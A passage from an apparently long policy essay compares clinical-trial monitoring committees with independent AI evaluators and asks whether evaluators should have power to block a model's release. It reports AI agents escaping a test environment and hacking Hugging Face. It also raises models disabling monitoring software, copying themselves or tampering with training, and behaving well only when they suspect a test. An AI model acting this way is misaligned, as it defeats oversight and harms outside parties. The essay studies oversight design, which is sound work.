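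The argument for binding authority also assumes that a committee with a veto would behave like a committee that advises. Members who knew that nobody would check their decision might wait for stronger evidence, and patients would take the tablet for longer. Or they might act sooner because they no longer had to persuade anyone.

Sponsors would also have more reason to choose accommodating members, and some committees are already far less independent than Fleming, Hennekens and colleagues (2014) recommend in *Enhancing Trial Integrity by Protecting the Independence of Data Monitoring Committees*. In *Urate-lowering therapy following a treat-to-target continuation strategy*, the protocol of a Dutch gout trial, all five committee members work at the clinic that sponsors the trial, and three of them are researchers on it. That may do little harm in a trial of when to stop a familiar gout drug.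 But if the law gave every committee a veto and still let sponsors choose the members, Tarn could comply by giving the veto to its own employees.

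## Whether independent AI evaluators should be able to block a release

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build AI models, programs that learn from huge amounts of data to write, code and carry out tasks on a computer. Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do and how it behaves, and may also let an independent organisation, called an evaluator, run tests. An evaluator is in some ways like a monitoring committee. The developer, which wants to sell the model, usually chooses the evaluator and shows it evidence that the public can't see.

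No independent AI evaluator is known to have the power to stop a release. Whether one should have it depends partly on what happens when a developer ignores a warning. Tarn's committee could write to the FDA, which can halt a trial, but an AI evaluator has fewer outside bodies to turn to.

### Testing before a release

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, surveyed developers about their safety work, OpenAI named the groups it used. They included METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do unaided; Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers; and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. For a model called o3, the testers received early versions and the candidates for the final release.

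The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power over their release. OpenAI told the survey that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", and it says that outside tests "supplement" the ones it runs under its own safety rules. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at an institute for AI evaluation, describes a cycle of tests and fixes before the developer decides whether to release the model.

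This gives evaluators slightly less authority than Tarn's committee, which recommends what Tarn should do. An evaluator that finds that a model can break into computer networks normally reports the finding, and the developer works out what it means for the release. If nobody has recommended anything, the developer can release the model without rejecting a recommendation.

METR has also tried a form of testing that isn't tied to releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its private information could appear in the public report. The companies therefore had some control over the public evidence, as Tarn would if it could edit its committee's report before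 the ethics committee read it.

### What the developers promised in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) when they escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

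In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff, instead of receiving a nearly finished model to test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September and spoke of giving evaluators the kind of access employees have.

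On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could work with an auditor as promised and still reject all of its advice.

The developers and evaluators then had to agree on terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

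OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. These are their tasks and some of the limits on them:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
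| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. They are harder to reconcile with Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than what Altman offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to let them in, but says the terms don't meet the promise.

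The harshest criticism comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026), which complains mainly that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sponsors generally pick the members of monitoring committees too, but Tarn's committee, once appointed, sees every death in the trial.

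### Where an embedded evaluator can take a warning

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest published terms for an independent evaluator. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. They can read the models' raw reasoning, records of earlier tests and some of OpenAI's safety documents. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

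Transluce can publish a report under its own editorial control, after OpenAI has had the chance to request the removal of confidential material. It will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, so if it found a serious problem in an unreleased model, the public would not learn about it from the report.

OpenAI's board would decide whether to delay a release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can also take disputes about its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

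So an outside evaluator already has a route to people who can block a release. The arrangement resembles the in-house arbiter at the National Cancer Institute's research centre, but it is weaker in that OpenAI's managers can disagree with Transluce without the committee's approval, and the published terms don't oblige the committee to answer. The committee is part of OpenAI, so nobody outside the organisation makes the decision.

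Apollo can speak publicly a little more freely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and treats as essential the right to explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

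By early December, Apollo had used its right to describe the limits it faced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". Outside researchers warned that Apollo might reach no definite conclusion. OpenAI had said it would provide models, training records, monitoring information and staff support.

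### Bodies outside the company

Monitoring committees can work as advisory bodies partly because an ethics committee or a regulator can stop the trial if a sponsor behaves badly. Some bodies have comparable power over AI, but they have a narrower scope or act later.

The nearest equivalent to FDA's clinical hold is in the European Union, where the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts test the model and advise the Commission, which makes the decision, and FDA uses its outside panels in roughly the same way.

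The Commission has power only within the EU, much as a hospital's ethics committee can close Tarn's trial only at its own hospital. A developer also doesn't need the Commission's permission before it releases a model, whereas a drug company can't sell a new drug without the regulator's approval.

The United States has no federal body with similar powers over AI models in general. A court could order a developer to change its behaviour, and California is suing OpenAI for such an order. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to find that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, make the company change its practices and take away any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to the technical and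 independent reports it had published.

Whatever the merits of the case, lawsuits are slow. California sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack, and filing only begins the process.

Legislators have considered other roles for evaluators. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A certifier could have withheld that protection but could not have stopped a release. Another bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

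Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing a law that would require government agencies or licensed third parties to test frontier models, the most capable ones. These evaluators would supply evidence to regulators, who could block a release, training or use inside the company if they judged the risks unacceptable.

The arrangements compare like this:

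| Arrangement | What an evaluator can do | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before a release | Report findings to the developer | The developer |
| White House accord | Assess the developer's safety practices | The developer |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Give its full findings to a board committee | OpenAI's management or board |
| EU AI Act | Test models for the Commission, if appointed | The Commission, within the EU |
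| California's lawsuit | No formal role | A judge, after harm |
| Amodei's proposed law | Carry out mandatory tests, if licensed | A regulator |

### When the developer stops itself

A developer can also hold back without outside advice. In the essay that set out his proposal, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The start of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data, moved from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and it was moving more than 100 technical employees to work on such problems.

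The delay shows that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, as several sponsors did when they stopped their trials. It doesn't show what a developer would do if an outsider asked for a delay its own managers thought unnecessary. Anthropic set the length of the pause and will decide when it has done enough. Amodei evidently doesn't think voluntary restraint is sufficient, since he wants a law.

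### A block on release may come too late

The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and the models involved were experimental. No veto over public releases would have prevented it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases its argument on this point. A model may cause serious damage inside the company long before its release, for example by running copies of itself without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model, and a test of the finished model can't show that. In a related claim, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models.

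Blocking a release is closest to a regulator's refusal to approve a drug for sale after the trials are over. A monitoring committee protects people while a trial is still running, and the embedded evaluators do similar work. If they are given any power to stop things, it would have to cover training and internal use as well as release, as it does in Amodei's proposal.

A veto over internal use would be much harder to enforce than one over release, because outsiders can see whether a company has released a model but not whether its researchers are still using one they agreed to shut down. An evaluator would need thorough access for such a veto to be useful.

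### The developer knows more than the evaluator

The comparison with trials is weakest on access to information. A monitoring committee has much of its influence because it has seen results that the sponsor hasn't.

An AI developer has no such blind spot, because it has run its own tests, usually many more than the evaluator, and it controls what the evaluator can see. This makes it much easier for the developer to defend rejecting the evaluator's advice. It can say that the evaluator misunderstood the system or saw too little of it, even if the developer was the one who limited access. Advice is likely to carry less weight here than in medicine, where sponsors seem to follow most of it.

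AI developers already have the results, so an evaluator can explain its advice in full. This removes one of the better arguments for binding authority, which is that a trial committee may have to reveal interim results to justify its advice, and doing so could compromise the trial.

A veto would also be a strange power to give an evaluator that has seen only part of the evidence, because the evaluator would have to choose between blocking a model that might be harmless and passing one it had not properly checked. A rule about missing evidence would help, like Siteman Cancer Center's rule on late monitoring reports. If developers had to delay a release whenever they refused an evaluator relevant access, they would have a reason to grant it.

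### Who is harmed, and whether a release can be undone

Tarn's 4,000 patients signed consent forms, their doctors know their names, and Tarn has to look after them if the trial stops. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and people whose data a model steals, or whose hospital it disrupts, may never have used the model or heard of the company that made it.

This supports giving outsiders more power over AI than they have over trials. A sponsor can argue that patients accepted a known risk when they enrolled, but a developer can't say this of strangers affected by a release. But the people who might benefit from a release are mostly strangers too, and an evaluator has no special knowledge of how to weigh their interests against those of the people it might harm. VEST's board had the same difficulty with heart patients, even though those patients were all taking the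 same drug.

Whether a developer can undo a release depends on how it releases the model. Most people use a model such as Claude through a service that Anthropic runs and can switch off. The model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, stay with the company. Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* points out that anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model on other computers. A developer can't get weights back once it has published them or someone has stolen them.

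The case for a power to block is therefore strongest for weights that a developer intends to publish. The effects of a wrong decision to publish them last as long as people want to use them. A hosted model is more like Tarn's tablet, which the company can withdraw. If the company withdraws a wrongly released model after two weeks, the release causes two weeks of harm, which the withdrawal doesn't reverse.

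### How good the tests are

Trials can support decisions to stop because deaths are easy to count and statisticians set the stopping boundaries in advance. Tests of AI models don't have measures or thresholds as settled as these. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR it was very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become more variable as tests move from a single model to several agents working together.

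Suppose a developer plans to release a model that does office work, and an evaluator gives it 200 practice tasks to see whether it ever switches off the software that monitors it. It never does, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, at that rate it would switch off the software 15,000 times a day.

Suppose the model switches off the software in six of the 200 tasks, and Fell had agreed not to release a model that did so more than 2% of the time. The measured rate is 3%, but the plausible range runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the evaluator can't say whether the model has passed. More tasks would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show how the model would behave in a real office, where the software and the instructions are different.

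The model may also recognise that it is being tested, and if it behaves well because it suspects a test, it may behave differently afterwards. Apollo lists this among the reasons why checking a finished model isn't enough. Heart drugs don't pose this problem, because their effects don't depend on whether anyone is monitoring the trial.

Even an investigation after the fact can be hard to trust. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to their report, as quoted in Mother Jones, these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers, and one of the investigators later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

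All this counts against a veto that depends on a fixed score. The AI field has no equivalent of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, and whoever chose the threshold would largely decide the outcome. But poor tests also give a developer little reason to be confident that its model is safe. An evaluator that finds something alarming with a crude test has a good reason to ask for time to run a better one, even if the result doesn't meet a formal threshold.

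### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Members of monitoring committees usually have other jobs, and the fees from any one sponsor should matter little to them. But groups like METR and Apollo exist to evaluate AI models, and they can't do that without the developers' cooperation. If an evaluator blocked a release, that developer might never give it access again.

Transluce avoids the most direct conflict of interest by taking no payment for its pilot, but someone still has to fund such groups. Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem is partly money and that evaluators need a workable way to support themselves. Developers' money can cause problems even when nobody behaves badly. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion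 and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Evaluators also depend on company staff who will talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

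A veto would increase these pressures. If an evaluator could hold up a product worth billions, the developer would care much more about which evaluator it got and what limits it could write into the contract. Investors who lost money might also sue the evaluator. Liability makes some people reluctant to serve on monitoring committees, and an evaluation nonprofit would face companies that, according to Reuters, are seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

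### What a wrong veto would cost

If Tarn wrongly stops its trial, the world may lose a useful drug for good. A model that an evaluator wrongly blocks will probably come out later, so the loss is usually a delay. But Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

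Blocking one company's model also protects people less than halting one company's trial. When MOXCON stopped, its patients stopped getting the drug. If an evaluator blocked Fell's model and a rival released a similar one the next week, the public would face much the same risk, and Fell would have lost its lead because it had let evaluators in. A rule covering every developer would largely remove this problem within one country, but not between countries.

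OpenAI has a different objection to holding models back. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and the company's chief scientist, who argued that the future would be safer with power widely distributed, so that more people can help society prepare for what AI does. They compared this to cars, which became safer through better roads and seat belts while people went on driving. Their argument would count against a veto that often kept models from the public, though they were not writing about evaluators.

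The comparison has some force, particularly against a block that covers only public release, because the company could keep using the model to build the next one while nobody outside could study it. But seat belts came after decades in which a great many people died on the roads, and a faulty car couldn't copy itself or hack into other companies. The argument is a good reason to keep blocks short and apply them to internal use as well, but not to release a model when an evaluator has found a specific danger that nobody has fixed.

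### What people have asked for

The public argument in 2026 has mostly been about what evaluators may see and say, and few people have asked for evaluators to have a veto. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks for independent evaluators whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. It also asks that they have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, a direct line to the company's board, and protection against retaliation, including lawsuits. It does not ask for power over releases, though it describes its list as incomplete.

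Evaluators have good reasons not to want the power to block a release. A group that publishes its findings without that power stays out of the decision, as an advisory committee does, and does not have to defend a block that turned out to be a mistake. METR and Apollo are also small, and their members are not accountable to voters and follow no public rules of procedure. If a regulator held the power instead, as Amodei proposes, the developer could appeal and the public could see who was responsible.

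The argument for giving evaluators a veto anyway is that American AI developers currently answer to no regulator like the FDA. The FDA can press Tarn to follow advice, but only OpenAI's board, the press and the threat of a slow lawsuit can press OpenAI to do so. On this view, evaluators should hold the veto until a government takes it over.

Without a law, the developer would have to grant the veto by contract, and could decline to renew the contract after the first disagreement. The veto would still have some value, because it would be embarrassing for a company to drop an evaluator for using a power it had publicly granted. But evaluators have had to negotiate hard for much less, including control over their own reports. A developer that won't let an evaluator speak freely to its staff is unlikely to let it stop a release.

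### Explaining, notifying and pausing

Short of a veto, the least demanding step would be to require companies to explain why they rejected an evaluator's advice. The evaluator would first have to state a recommendation, which most current arrangements don't require. If Fell's evaluator advised delaying the model until it stopped switching off the monitoring software, Fell could still release it, but would have to publish its reasons alongside the advice. The open letter comes close to this when it asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from those of the company's staff.

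A duty to explain would work better for AI than for drugs in one way, because a drug sponsor's published reasons could reveal interim results and spoil the trial. Fell has no trial to spoil, although it would have trade secrets and might not want to tell criminals exactly what its model could do. The duty's weakness is that the developer knows much more than its readers, so Fell could easily write a confident paragraph that nobody outside could check, unless the evaluator had the right to reply.

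Notifying a regulator can bring the same disagreement to someone with the power to act. The Dutch rule for trials requires such notice, and in Europe the Commission could receive notices about AI models. In the United States, a notice would go to an office that couldn't block the release, but it might still be useful later, because a written warning that a company had ignored would be strong evidence in a case like California's.

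Either step requires a contract that leaves the evaluator free to speak. According to Reuters, some existing contracts can bar evaluators from including confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. As with committee members, the remedy is for both sides to agree, before the work begins, on an exception that lets evaluators share such information with regulators.

A temporary hold would do more for the people at risk. The developer would lose by stalling, so it would have reason to answer questions and open its records quickly.

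Anthropic has set itself a small hold of this kind. For the first 14 days after it trains a model with a new level of ability, its researchers won't use the model to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work once they judge it safe for internal use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. An evaluator could reasonably ask in return that OpenAI delay the release while it makes the fixes.

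Evaluators also need much less certainty to justify a short hold than a long block. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do as much harm as delaying a good one for 50 weeks. If an investigation during the hold would settle whether the model is dangerous, a two-week hold is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 4%. Blocking the model for half a year is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 34%. A different assumption would change both figures, but the short hold would still have the lower threshold. If the tests are so poor that two more weeks would reveal nothing, though, the hold only postpones the same disagreement.

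So a hold would need rules about how it ends. Fell's evaluator might have 14 days to run further tests, after which the model could be released unless a regulator extended the hold. In the United States nobody could extend it, so Fell could wait for it to expire. Fell would at least have to use those two weeks to answer a specific concern, which is more than any rule required of MOXCON's sponsors.
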